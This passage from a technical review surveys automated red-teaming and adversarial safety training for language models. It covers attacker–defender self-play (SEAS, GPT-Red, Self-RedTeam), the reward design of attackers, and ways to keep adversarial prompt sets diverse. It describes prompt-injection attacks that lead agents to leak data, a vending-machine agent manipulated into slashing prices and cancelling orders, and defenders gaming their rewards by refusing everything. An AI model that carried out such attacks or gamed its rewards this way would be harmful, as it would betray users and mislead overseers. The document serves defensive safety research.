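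| | Original defender | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker after round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Attacker after round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Attacker after round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

By the end of training, the defender could learn almost nothing more from the original attacker's prompts. The updated attackers still succeeded 51% to 74% of the time against the defender from the same round. On a fixed test set, the final defender gave harmful answers to 7% of prompts, down from 62% before training, so it looked much safer on that test than against the newest attacker.

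Diao and colleagues didn't set out to select prompts with mixed results, but SEAS also favours them because it builds each of the defender's DPO pairs from a safe and an unsafe answer that the defender gave to the same prompt. With five answers per prompt, the chance of getting a usable pair is 94% at p = 0.5 and 41% at p = 0.1.

### Attackers that fall behind

New prompts from an old attacker also become less effective as defenders grow more capable. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, covering 29 targets. They removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so that these models would write attacks, then ran four published attack methods on 50 harmful requests. Each attacker had up to 25 tries per request, and a request counted as a success if any try worked.

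They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning. The capability gap is the log-odds of the attacker's score minus the log-odds of the target's. For a fixed target, ASR follows an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve in this gap. The median curve is

log-odds of ASR = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

If both models have the same score, the formula gives an ASR of 31%. An attacker that scores 80% against a target that scores 60% would succeed on 71% of requests, and if the scores were reversed, it would succeed on 8%. These figures allow the attacker 25 tries, so individual prompts would generally have lower harmful rates.

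Four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. One of them was Llama-3-8B, the larger of the two models that Gupta and colleagues trained. The attackers in this study also had no practice at attacking. Panfilov and colleagues note that training might make a weak model a much stronger attacker than its test scores suggest, which their curve wouldn't capture. The curve does show why a developer who tests each new model with the same old attacker shouldn't read a falling success rate as evidence of better safety training.

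### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger system of this type in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). It trained the attacker, GPT-Red, with about as much computation as it had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that an AI system reads while working for someone else. The attack succeeds if the system follows them, for example by sending out private data. Training also covered harmful requests of the kind found in WildJailbreak, but less extensively.

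The method is self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. Each episode has five stages:

1. The system draws a task, a defender, a place to insert the attack and a goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker drafts attacks and tries them on the defender. It can see the results and revise its drafts before it submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject invalid attacks, such as ones that alter text a real attacker couldn't reach. These earn no reward.
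4. The defender meets the submitted attack partway through its task and continues from there.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes its original task. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

Requiring the defender to complete the task prevents it from earning rewards by stopping work whenever something looks suspicious. *CoER* (2026), another system for prompt injection, measures the share of episodes in which the defender finishes its task and the attack fails, for the same purpose. A defender that does nothing would have an ASR of zero but would also score zero on this measure.

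Harmful requests often involve no legitimate task to complete, so they need a different reward. A grader scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. Two filters remove attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation and attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation.

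Wallace and colleagues studied how training progressed in smaller experiments, where the attacker tried to make a GPT-5-series model break its developer's instructions. Whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, the attack success rate dropped and the attacker moved on to another. The attacks progressed from simple attempts to override the instructions to more complex ones, including text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, so difficulty increased without a preset schedule.

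Defenders also trained against a fixed attacker, both when it could practise on the defender and when it could not. Self-play produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out tests.

With only one defender, the attacker often repeated a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths encouraged it to target each one's particular weakness. In one run against nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. The final version of GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of earlier models, including GPT-5.5.

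The finished attacker also worked outside its training tasks. It succeeded in more scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition than human attackers did against the same defender. It also got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price, order an expensive item and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### How OpenAI chose attacks for GPT-5.6

OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, which it released in 2026. For one set of attacks, Wallace and colleagues measured each attack's success rate over several trials against a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

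This method selects attacks by success rate, but its purpose was to create a difficult test. Wallace and colleagues don't compare it with training on the stronger half or a random half. They also don't say what success rate separated the halves. If the median attack worked 90% of the time, the weaker half could contain many prompts with intermediate success rates, but if it worked 10% of the time, nearly all the training attacks would have had low success rates.

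They describe checks for whether an attack is valid, but no filter that keeps only attacks with mixed results or with success rates in a middle band. They also don't name the reinforcement learning algorithm, so we can't tell whether it ignores groups with identical rewards, as GRPO does. *AEGIS* (2025), a smaller system that protects automatic graders from manipulation, passed the hardest attacks it had found to the defender's next round of training, which is the opposite of the split used for GPT-5.6.

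GPT-5.6 did well against attacks stronger than those in its training data. Wallace and colleagues tested it on the stronger half of the attacks, on held-out datasets, and on agentic coding, which they had excluded from training. During training, the share of attacks it resisted rose to more than 50% on every test and to 89% on one. GPT-Red also wrote new attacks for scenarios from the public competition, and fewer than 4% succeeded against GPT-5.6. Attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning had been especially effective against GPT-5.1, which resisted only 5.2% of them, but GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

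This suggests that weaker attacks can prepare a model for stronger ones, as Fu, Ding and colleagues found for attacks of different lengths. However, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red. Most of the tests also used attacks from GPT-Red or related attackers, so GPT-5.6 had already trained against similar attacks. The competition's original human-written attacks are a more independent test, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, but those attacks were written for older models. Wallace and colleagues say they measured over-refusal but give no figures for it.

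### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, which trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. Training started with 26,000 plainly worded requests from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. The model rewrote half of the harmful requests as attacks and half of the harmless ones as harmless requests that look like attacks, then answered both the rewritten requests and the rest. The attacker wins if the defender answers a harmful request harmfully or refuses a harmless one, so a defender that refuses everything loses on the harmless requests.

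Liu and colleagues support the method by proving that, in an idealised game, the defender answers every possible prompt safely at Nash equilibrium. At such an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In their game, a harmful answer earns the defender −1, a safe answer earns at least 0, and the attacker receives the opposite amount.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt still draws a harmful answer from the defender. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward to −1. But the defender could earn at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would change its strategy, and the players couldn't have been at equilibrium.

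As Liu and colleagues say, the theorem doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge, so an answer that the judge wrongly approves doesn't violate the guarantee. The proof assumes that the attacker can write any prompt, because it depends on the attacker switching to whichever prompt works.

The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. A defender that samples its answers only has to earn a non-negative reward on average. If a good safe answer earns +1, the defender could answer a prompt harmfully up to half the time and still meet that requirement. The proof therefore guarantees a harmful rate of zero only if no safe answer earns more than a refusal, which earns zero. In the actual training, refusing a harmful request earned the highest available reward. This removes the problem for harmful prompts,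 but the rewards differ from those in the theorem.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the attacker produced more varied prompts when the defender was also learning. They used GPT-4o to sort attacks into 35 known tactics. When the attacker trained alone against a fixed defender, one tactic made up 86.3% of its attacks. When the two trained together through self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. The attacker trained alone also drifted from its instructions, and only about 60% of its rewritten requests kept the harmful or harmless intent of the originals.

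The table shows the effect on the largest defender, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first two columns use adversarial prompts and adversarially framed benign prompts from WildJailbreak. The third shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on ordinary instructions. Some versions also used SFT on the original model's answers to harmless prompts.

| Training | ASR | Framed benign prompts answered | Answers preferred |
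|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender alone | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender alone, with SFT | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with SFT | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model much safer than training the defender alone, with only slightly more over-refusal. Adding SFT restored the quality of ordinary answers but reversed part of the safety improvement.

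The comparison probably overstates the value of a learning attacker, though. According to the description of the training data, the defender trained alone appears to have seen only plainly worded requests, while half of the requests in self-play were rewritten. That defender quickly learned to answer nearly all of its training requests safely, and then had little left to learn from them. Training a defender on WildJailbreak's existing adversarial prompts would better test whether attacks need to change during training.

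Self-play also left the defender vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns of conversation. A system that plans such attacks succeeded 66% of the time against the trained 14B model, down from 76% before training. Its success rate against the 7B model fell only from 88% to 80%.

### Resetting the attacker

In Self-RedTeam and GPT-Red, the attacker keeps what it has learned as the defender changes. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) instead resets the attacker regularly. The attacker's reward rises with a classifier's estimate of the probability that the defender's answer is harmful. The attacker trains with a GFlowNet, a method designed to sample many good prompts in proportion to their reward instead of finding only the best one.

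Even with this method, the attacker kept returning to the failures that were easiest to find. Yun and colleagues therefore paused the attack at intervals and used SFT to train the defender to refuse the successful prompts collected so far, so that those prompts then earned little reward. They also reset the attacker to its original state, so that it wouldn't keep using its old methods, and resumed the search. After five rounds, they trained the final defender on the prompts from all the rounds.

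In this "easy-to-hard curriculum", "easy" refers to how quickly the attacker finds a prompt. The defender may respond harmfully to the earliest prompts at a very high rate, which would make them the hardest for the defender. The order of the prompts comes from changes in the defender rather than from a fixed schedule like those used for image classifiers and DPO.

Yun and colleagues trained one defender on prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet attacker and another on prompts from Active Attacks, then attacked each defender with the method it hadn't been trained against. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the first defender, while the ordinary attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against the second. These rates come from attacks on different defenders, so the improvement of more than 400 times reported in the conference abstract for *Active Attacks* doesn't mean that one attacker's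 success rate rose from 0.07% to 31.28%.

The defender's extra training added only about 6% to the running time, or 78 minutes on top of 22.5 hours. Yun and colleagues also used the prompts, which they had collected by attacking a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to train nine other models with up to 70 billion. These models resisted between 97% and 99% of test attacks, although some of these attacks came from the same method that had produced the training prompts.

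Active Attacks trains the defender without harmless requests to balance the refusals. Yun and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, and their six tests of general ability cover knowledge and reasoning. Some of the prompts the method found are questions that a good model should answer, such as whether it is wrong to dislike people of another race. A defender trained to refuse that question could resist almost every attack and still be less useful.

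### What the attacker should earn

An attacker that earns 1 for success and 0 for failure has an expected reward equal to the prompt's success rate, p, so its best prompts are those that always succeed. Those prompts are among the least useful for training a defender with GRPO.

A GFlowNet attacker has the same preference, but weaker. It samples each prompt in proportion to the prompt's probability under the original model multiplied by e^(p/β), where β controls how strongly reward matters. With β = 0.1, it would sample a prompt with p = 1 about 148 times as often as an equally natural prompt with p = 0.5. Testing drafts, as GPT-Red does, probably strengthens the preference too, because the attacker can discard prompts that only work sometimes.

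The conflict matters less with some training methods. Active Attacks trains its defender by SFT on refusals, and SFT has the strongest effect on prompts that most often get harmful responses. A strong defender can also limit the attacker to prompts that work half the time, even if the attacker is trained to find prompts that always work. The success rates of 51% to 74% in SEAS might be an example, but they are averages and don't show how often individual prompts succeed.

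A developer could instead reward the attacker for learnability, p(1 − p). GPT-Red, Self-RedTeam, Active Attacks and SEAS all reward success, so their results don't show how well this would work. The attacker would need more than one answer to each prompt, because a single answer can't reveal a mixed result. If s of K answers are harmful, an unbiased estimate of learnability is

s(K − s) / (K(K − 1)).

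With four answers, the attacker would earn 0.33 for two harmful answers, 0.25 for one or three, and nothing for none or four.

This reward would give the attacker nothing for a prompt that always works, so the defender's worst failures might never appear in the training data. The attacker could also get the maximum reward by writing prompts whose answers the judge labels inconsistently. The defender can't learn to handle those prompts, so the attacker would keep getting rewarded for them. It may be safer to reward success and then sort the attacker's prompts by harmful rate, using the ones that always work for SFT and those with intermediate rates for GRPO.

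The attacker's training also needs mixed results. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacker writes 16 attacks for each harmful request and learns by comparing their rewards. If 5% of attacks succeed, 56% of these groups contain both a success and a failure, but if 1% succeed, only 15% of groups do. A defender that improves too quickly can therefore leave the attacker with nothing to learn from, which would soon end the defender's progress too. Including older, weaker defenders, as OpenAI did, should help keep some successes in the data.

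Partial rewards are another way to give the attacker a signal. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) scores the defender's answer for relevance (a), harmful content (c) and detail (d), and pays the attacker

a × (c + d) / 200.

If each score runs from 0 to 10, an answer with 8 for relevance, 3 for harm and 5 for detail gets 0.32 overall. This partial credit lets the attacker improve before any attack fully succeeds. But a score of 0.5 may mean that the defender gives a mildly harmful answer every time, so a developer can't conclude from it that half of the answers are harmful.

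Any reward for success also gives the attacker an incentive to replace the original request with a less harmful one, or with something else altogether, because the replacement can still count as a success. *Learning to Attack and Defend* therefore gives almost no reward to a prompt that abandons its original goal, however well written it is. *CHASE* (2026) multiplies its scores for getting past the defender and for keeping the original intent, because if it added them, a high score on one could make up for a poor score on the other.

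Attackers exploit errors in the grader too. In one of OpenAI's tests, the developer's instructions banned emojis and other symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly used ambiguous cases like this. A defender trained on such a case learns to avoid a harmless answer, so training against a stronger attacker requires a more accurate grader.

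The defender can exploit its reward by refusing everything. *MAGIC* (2026) penalises the defender for refusing safe requests as well as for answering harmful ones. Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam does the same, but this didn't prevent excessive refusals in every model. Without the private reasoning that each player normally does before answering, their Llama-3.1-8B model answered only 52.8% of adversarially framed benign prompts, compared with 93.6% with private reasoning and additional supervised fine-tuning.

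### Repetition and forgetting

Training the attacker and defender together could also produce a cycle. Suppose the attacker switches from role-play to false claims of authority. If the defender loses its resistance to role-play while learning to resist the new attack, the attacker can switch back. The two models would keep beating each other in turn without improving overall.

Attackers and defenders that train together may get better against their current opponents but worse against earlier ones. Testing new attackers against old defenders, and old attackers against new defenders, can reveal this. The SEAS results show little sign of it. Every attacker did worse against the final defender than against the original one, and each new attacker did better than the previous one against every defender. Wallace and colleagues found a similar pattern in their smaller experiments, where later attackers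 were almost always better at breaking every version of the defender, including versions they hadn't trained against. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

Three rounds of SEAS are too few to rule out longer cycles. Mixing attacks from earlier rounds into the training data is an easy precaution, and Active Attacks does this by training the final defender on prompts from all its rounds.

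Repetition is a more common problem than cycling in these experiments. GPT-Red's attacks became repetitive when it faced a single defender, as did those of Self-RedTeam's attacker when it trained alone. A learning defender doesn't always prevent this. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* describes attacks that become less varied even though the defender keeps training. Its models take turns, with two attacker updates followed by one defender update, and the attacker trains on only 96 harmful requests. In joint training, Self-RedTeam's attacker worked from about 13,000 requests against a defender that changed at every step, which may be why its attacks stayed more varied.

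The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), considers whether the narrowing comes from changes in the defender, from some attacks working better from the start, or from a reward given only for success. Halving the learning rate prevented the narrowing. This suggests that the speed of training matters as well as the reward, because an attacker that changes too much after each success may abandon other tactics before it has tried them often enough.

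A defender can also overfit to its own attacker. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that, as expected, a defender was fairly robust against the attacker it trained with. A developer therefore needs a different attacker for the final test, preferably one that can adapt to the finished defender.

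## Does choosing by success rate leave gaps in coverage?

Choosing adversarial prompts only by success rate can leave a whole category of harm out of the training set, even if it is as damaging as the categories included. In 2021, experiments on question answering found a related problem. Questions that had fooled a model were usually worse training data than questions drawn at random from the same pool. Developers have several ways to keep a selection varied, but most of the evidence for these methods is about how many different attacks they find. Only a few experiments trained a target model on those attacks and then tested it on unseen ones.

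### Two harms with different success rates

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 prompts about fraud, each with p near 0.5, and 1,000 about self-harm, each with p near 0.02. The developer can train on only half the pool. Learnability is 0.25 for the fraud prompts and about 0.02 for the self-harm prompts, so ranking by learnability selects every fraud prompt and no self-harm prompts. Ranking by harmful rate or keeping only prompts with p between 0.1 and 0.9 gives the same result.

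Now suppose that users send 1,000 requests like the fraud prompts each day and 25,000 like the self-harm prompts. Each category then produces 500 harmful answers a day. If training on the fraud prompts lowers the log-odds of a harmful answer to fraud requests by 3, the daily fraud total falls to about 47. The effect on self-harm depends on how much of the training carries over, which the harmful rate doesn't show. If none does, the self-harm total stays at 500. If the log-odds for self-harm fall by half as much as those for fraud, the total falls to about 113, and if they fall by the same amount, it falls to about 25.

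The developer may still be right to start with fraud. By the GRPO formula, one training step lowers p about 46 times as much at 0.5 as at 0.02, which outweighs the 25-fold difference in requests. Once the fraud prompts fall to about 0.21, a step on self-harm prevents more harmful answers. But a developer who keeps selecting by learnability would stay with fraud until its rate had also fallen to 0.02. (With groups of eight rollouts, the best time to switch comes later, because 85% of groups for a self-harm prompt would contain no harmful answer.)

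Success rates don't measure severity or frequency. If a harmful answer about self-harm does ten times as much damage as one about fraud, the two categories do equal damage when self-harm requests are only 2.5 times as common. A developer could get a better ranking by multiplying frequency, severity and the expected fall in p, but frequency and severity are hard to estimate. Logs record what past users asked for, and attackers may ask for something else.

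Attackers can also repeat a prompt. If it gets a harmful answer 2% of the time (p = 0.02), an attacker who tries it 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one. When one answer is enough to cause harm, such as usable instructions for a weapon, a 2% rate gives little protection against a persistent attacker.

### Questions written to fool a model

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) used a randomised experiment to test whether people produce better training data by writing questions that a model gets wrong. Workers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each, marking the answers in the passage. Some saw the answers of a live model, either BERT or ELECTRA (two early language models), and earned a bonus for every question it got wrong. Others wrote questions without a model.

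Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets for BERT, each with about 11,300 questions and the same number of questions per passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the second was a random sample of all the questions the workers had written while trying to fool it, and the third came from workers who saw no model. The table shows the average of the published scores for RoBERTa, another early model, after training on each set. A score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one.

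| Training questions | Three adversarial test sets | Twelve other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Random draw from those written to fool BERT | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| Written without a model | 24.3% | 43.9% |

Training RoBERTa on questions written to fool a model helped it on other adversarial questions, but keeping only the successful ones brought no further gain. On all twelve of the other test sets, training on the successful questions gave a lower score than training on a random draw from all the questions written to fool the model. Adding 23,100 ordinary questions to each training set brought the random draw to 47.0%, almost level with the 47.7% for questions written without a model, but the successful questions reached only 42.2%.

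Selecting by success changes the mix of questions. Of the held-out questions written without a model, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". Of the held-out questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who". Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was already good with dates and people, so questions about them rarely earned a bonus. Questions with the wrong answer marked may also have contributed, since they are very likely to "fool" a model that answers correctly, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

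These models give the same answer to a question every time, so a question that a model gets wrong is like a prompt with p = 1. The result is therefore stronger evidence against choosing the hardest prompts than against choosing intermediate ones. But both rules discard prompts that the model handles well, and training without those prompts may make the model worse at handling them.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

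Kaushik and colleagues collected their questions against fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied what happens when the model keeps learning as workers try to fool it. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it. Workers wrote 550 statements in each of 20 rounds, all about the same ten passages. One group wrote against a model that was updated after every round, another against a fixed model, and a third without a model.

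The test set was about 1,000 statements that experts wrote without trying to fool a model. Training on statements written without a model gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but then progress slowed. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written to fool the updated model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people, and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on statements written without one.

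Variety may explain part of the difference. In samples of equal size, the statements written against the updated model contained about 25,600 different word pairs, compared with 23,300 in the ordinary ones. They were also the least similar to one another, while statements written against the fixed model were slightly more similar to one another than ordinary ones, probably because the same tricks kept working. Self-play attackers that trained against a fixed defender also became repetitive.

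The improvement didn't extend to two standard test sets with other passages, where the models from all three groups scored about the same as the model they started from. This helps reconcile the two studies, since in both, adversarial data helped most on tests that resembled it.

For safety training, the result supports remeasuring success rates as the model changes, but it is weaker evidence for using those rates to filter prompts. Wallace, Williams and colleagues trained on every statement that passed a check for correctness, including those that failed to fool the model. Their training data is therefore closer to the random draw in the question-answering experiment than to the successful questions.

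### Different words, tactics and harms

A pool of prompts can be varied in one way and narrow in another. *TRIDENT* (2025) distinguishes variety in wording, harmful content and jailbreak tactics. A thousand differently worded requests for help with the same credit-card scam have almost no variety in harmful content. Fourteen requests for different crimes that all use the same role-play cover many harms but only one jailbreak tactic.

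Many measures of variety depend only on wording. Self-BLEU, for example, measures how many word sequences the prompts share, so paraphrasing alone can improve the score. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) instead uses semantic entropy, which groups texts by meaning. If a share qᵢ of the prompts falls into group i, the entropy is −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ. A thousand paraphrases of one request score 0, and a thousand prompts divided equally among five meanings score log 5, or about 1.6.

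Even semantic entropy doesn't measure which harms the prompts cover. Prompts spread evenly across five kinds of fraud have the same semantic entropy as prompts spread evenly across fraud, self-harm, weapons, hate speech and election interference. To find out whether a harm is missing, a developer needs a list of harms to check the prompts against.

### Quotas and how to define the categories

With such a list, the simplest remedy is a quota, where the developer ranks prompts within each category and takes the same number from each. In the example, that means 500 fraud prompts and 500 self-harm prompts. Even 64 rollouts measure such low rates as those for self-harm imprecisely, so the ranking within that category would be mostly noise, and a random choice would do about as well.

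DPO with supplied responses would suit the self-harm prompts better than GRPO, which would waste most of its groups on them. A category may not need a large quota, because Staged-Competence sharply reduced harmful answers even in categories with few training examples.

Developers often define the harms they care about with a fixed list of requests. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out that no list can include every risk, and that extending one takes time whenever a safety policy changes. They add that if the developer has trained the model to refuse the listed requests, a better score may mean that the model has memorised them. Their method starts instead from written policies, using the 14 harm categories of the safety classifier Llama Guard and their definitions. The attacking model reads a policy and writes thousands of prompts that might violate it.

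The evaluation measures coverage and diversity separately. A category counts as covered if more than 10% of the attacker's prompts both succeed and differ enough in wording from earlier successes. Diversity is the number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts in a category. A third measure, fidelity, compares the prompts with what real users type.

The coverage measure depends heavily on Hu and colleagues' definition of success, which requires all five sampled responses to be harmful. A prompt with p = 0.5 passes that test only 3% of the time, and one with p = 0.9 passes 59%. An attacker could therefore fill a category with prompts that work half the time, and the category would still count as uncovered. A developer who selects prompts with intermediate success rates would need a looser definition.

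Hu and colleagues also trained the attacker on its own successful prompts. The table shows the effect of training on 2,000 successful prompts per category, and of choosing those 2,000 from a set of 5,000 by repeatedly finding the two most similar prompts and deleting one.

| Attacker | Categories covered | Average success rate | Topics per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 |
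| Trained on successful prompts | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 |
| Trained after removing similar prompts | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 |

Training on successes alone made the attacker much more effective and increased the number of categories its prompts covered, but narrowed the range of topics within them. Removing similar prompts first nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by less than four points. A developer could apply the same step to a target model's training set after filtering by harmful rate, since removing similar prompts requires embeddings but no further rollouts.

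When the attacker learned from nine categories, its success rate also rose in other categories, but that improvement shrank once it had more than about 3,000 examples per category.

Hu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse the successful prompts, attacked it again, and repeated both steps once. The success rate of the untrained attacker fell from 21.1% to 13.7%. When they retrained the attacker after each round, its success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%. The target model therefore remained vulnerable to new prompts even after training on many topics. They didn't train another target on a narrower set of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the variety contributed.

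### A grid of harms and styles

Even with a quota for each category of harm, every prompt in a category could use the same tactic. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses a grid in which each row might be a category of harm and each column a style of attack. With ten of each, the grid has 100 cells, and the method searches for a strong prompt for each.

It adapts MAP-Elites, a "quality-diversity" algorithm that looks for the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall. In the loop described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the system picks a prompt from the grid and a cell for the new one, and a language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. The target model responds, and a judge decides whether the new prompt beats the one already in the cell. Rewriting works because a prompt that succeeds for one kind of crime often needs only small changes to succeed for another.

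The judge compares each prompt only with others in the same cell, so a fraud prompt with a high success rate can't displace a self-harm prompt with a low one. This would solve the problem in the example with two harms. However, the judge still favours the most successful prompt in each cell, so the grid may fill with prompts that almost always succeed. A developer who wants prompts with intermediate success rates could change the judge's rule to prefer the prompt with the highest learnability in each cell.

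The grid covers only the features and categories chosen for it, so it leaves out any tactic that nobody has thought of. Its creators acknowledge that they fix these labels in advance, and that the grid's size limits each run to hundreds of prompts unless each cell stores several. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* argues that safety fine-tuning needs diverse data to protect against a wide range of attacks, but a fair test of a grid as training data would have to use attack styles from outside it.

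### Attackers that look for variety

An attacker can search for varied prompts without a list of categories. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a GFlowNet, the method that Active Attacks later built on, to sample prompts in proportion to their reward. The reward combines a classifier's harmfulness score for the target's responses with a measure of how natural the prompt looks.

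Sampling prompts in proportion to reward didn't work well by itself against models with safety training, because few prompts received a high reward. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which they collected every prompt from the search that passed thresholds for harm and naturalness, then trained a new attacker to imitate them. This stage weighted all the prompts equally, so the best ones couldn't dominate the training.

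The table shows how often each attacker's prompts succeeded against Gemma-2b-it, the small Google model the attacker had trained against, and against two models it hadn't seen.

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with a bonus for novelty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 6.2% | 43.6% |
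| GFlowNet with second stage | 85.2% | 30.0% | 66.6% |

The attacker with the highest success rate on Gemma was the least useful for coverage because it had learned to write almost the same prompt every time. That prompt also worked on Mistral but failed on the other nine models tested. The novelty bonus led to more varied prompts, but none of them succeeded.

For safety training, Lee and colleagues then took 1,024 prompts from each attacker, had Gemma write refusals to them, and trained a separate copy of Gemma on each set. The copy trained on prompts from the two-stage attacker resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers best. None of the other copies could resist the two-stage attacker.

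This is direct evidence that varied prompts improve robustness to unseen prompts, but the test was fairly easy. One of the opposing attackers repeated a single prompt, and another had never succeeded against Gemma. All the attackers wrote short requests of a similar kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would protect against a new jailbreak tactic.

Like the reward in Active Attacks, this one is higher for prompts that always work than for those with mixed results. It averages the logarithm of the classifier's score over several responses, so low scores count heavily. Suppose one prompt always scores 0.9, and another, equally natural, scores 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. With β at 0.1, the attacker would sample the first about 59,000 times as often as the second. The second stage evens out the weights among prompts above the threshold, but a mixed prompt may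 never reach that threshold. Lee and colleagues therefore found many different prompts that nearly always work, which is not the same as covering intermediate success rates.

GFlowNet attackers can also lose their variety. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek et al., 2026) reports that noisy rewards make them unstable and speed up their collapse into a few kinds of prompt. Part of the instability comes from estimating the total reward of all possible prompts, which is needed to convert each prompt's reward into a probability. Kwon and colleagues compare prompts in pairs instead. A prompt with twice the reward of another should be twice as likely, whatever the total is, so the total doesn't need to be estimated.

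### Putting variety and harm into one score

A developer may want one number for choosing among attackers. Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, use the harmonic mean of diversity D and toxicity T:

2DT / (D + T).

ToxiPrompt first trains an attacker to write novel prompts and then trains it to make the target's responses more toxic. It uses the harmonic mean of diversity and toxicity to choose which version of the attacker to keep, so variety can't make up for weak attacks. An attacker with a diversity of 0.9 and a toxicity of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of only 0.18.

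The final version had a diversity of 0.97 and a toxicity of 0.65, for a harmonic mean of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the best competing method. However, diversity is calculated as 1 minus Self-BLEU, so it measures only wording. An attacker could get a high diversity score by paraphrasing requests for the same harm. The toxicity score comes from Perspective, a service designed to detect abusive comments, so politely worded instructions for a crime may score low.

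Toxicity here is also the score of the worst of several responses to a prompt. With ten responses, a prompt that succeeds 10% of the time (p = 0.1) would have a 65% chance of producing at least one harmful answer and scoring like a prompt that always works. This helps coverage by keeping rarely successful prompts eligible for selection, but it makes them harder to distinguish from prompts that always work.

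Lee and Lee used their prompts to test models rather than to train them. The attacker beat the best competing method on Qwen and Mistral models it hadn't trained against. This shows that the attacks work on other models, but it doesn't show whether safety training on them would protect against other attacks.

### Do varied prompts protect against unseen attacks?

The best test would hold the harms and the amount of data constant and vary only the tactics. *TRIDENT* comes close. It trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on three versions of the same harmful instructions, two with a single jailbreak tactic each and one with a mixture. All three were equally varied in wording and harms, and the mixture produced the safest model. Training also reduced the success of tactics that weren't in the training data, which *TRIDENT* attributes to similarities among tactics.

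*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) found a similar benefit for a method that teaches a model to draft an answer and check it for safety before responding. One version trained on 63,000 examples from WildJailbreak alone, and another also trained on examples from three automated attack methods. The second version better resisted two attacks that neither had trained on, TAP and ReNeLLM. TAP extends PAIR, one of the three added methods, so it wasn't entirely new to that version.

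The second version also had more training data, but that probably wasn't the main reason, since a model trained on 500 examples in the same work was already strongly robust. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) likewise found that training on a quarter to a half of the available attack examples usually made models about as safe as training on all of them. If extra examples of familiar attacks add little, a developer can replace some of them with examples of less common harms and tactics.

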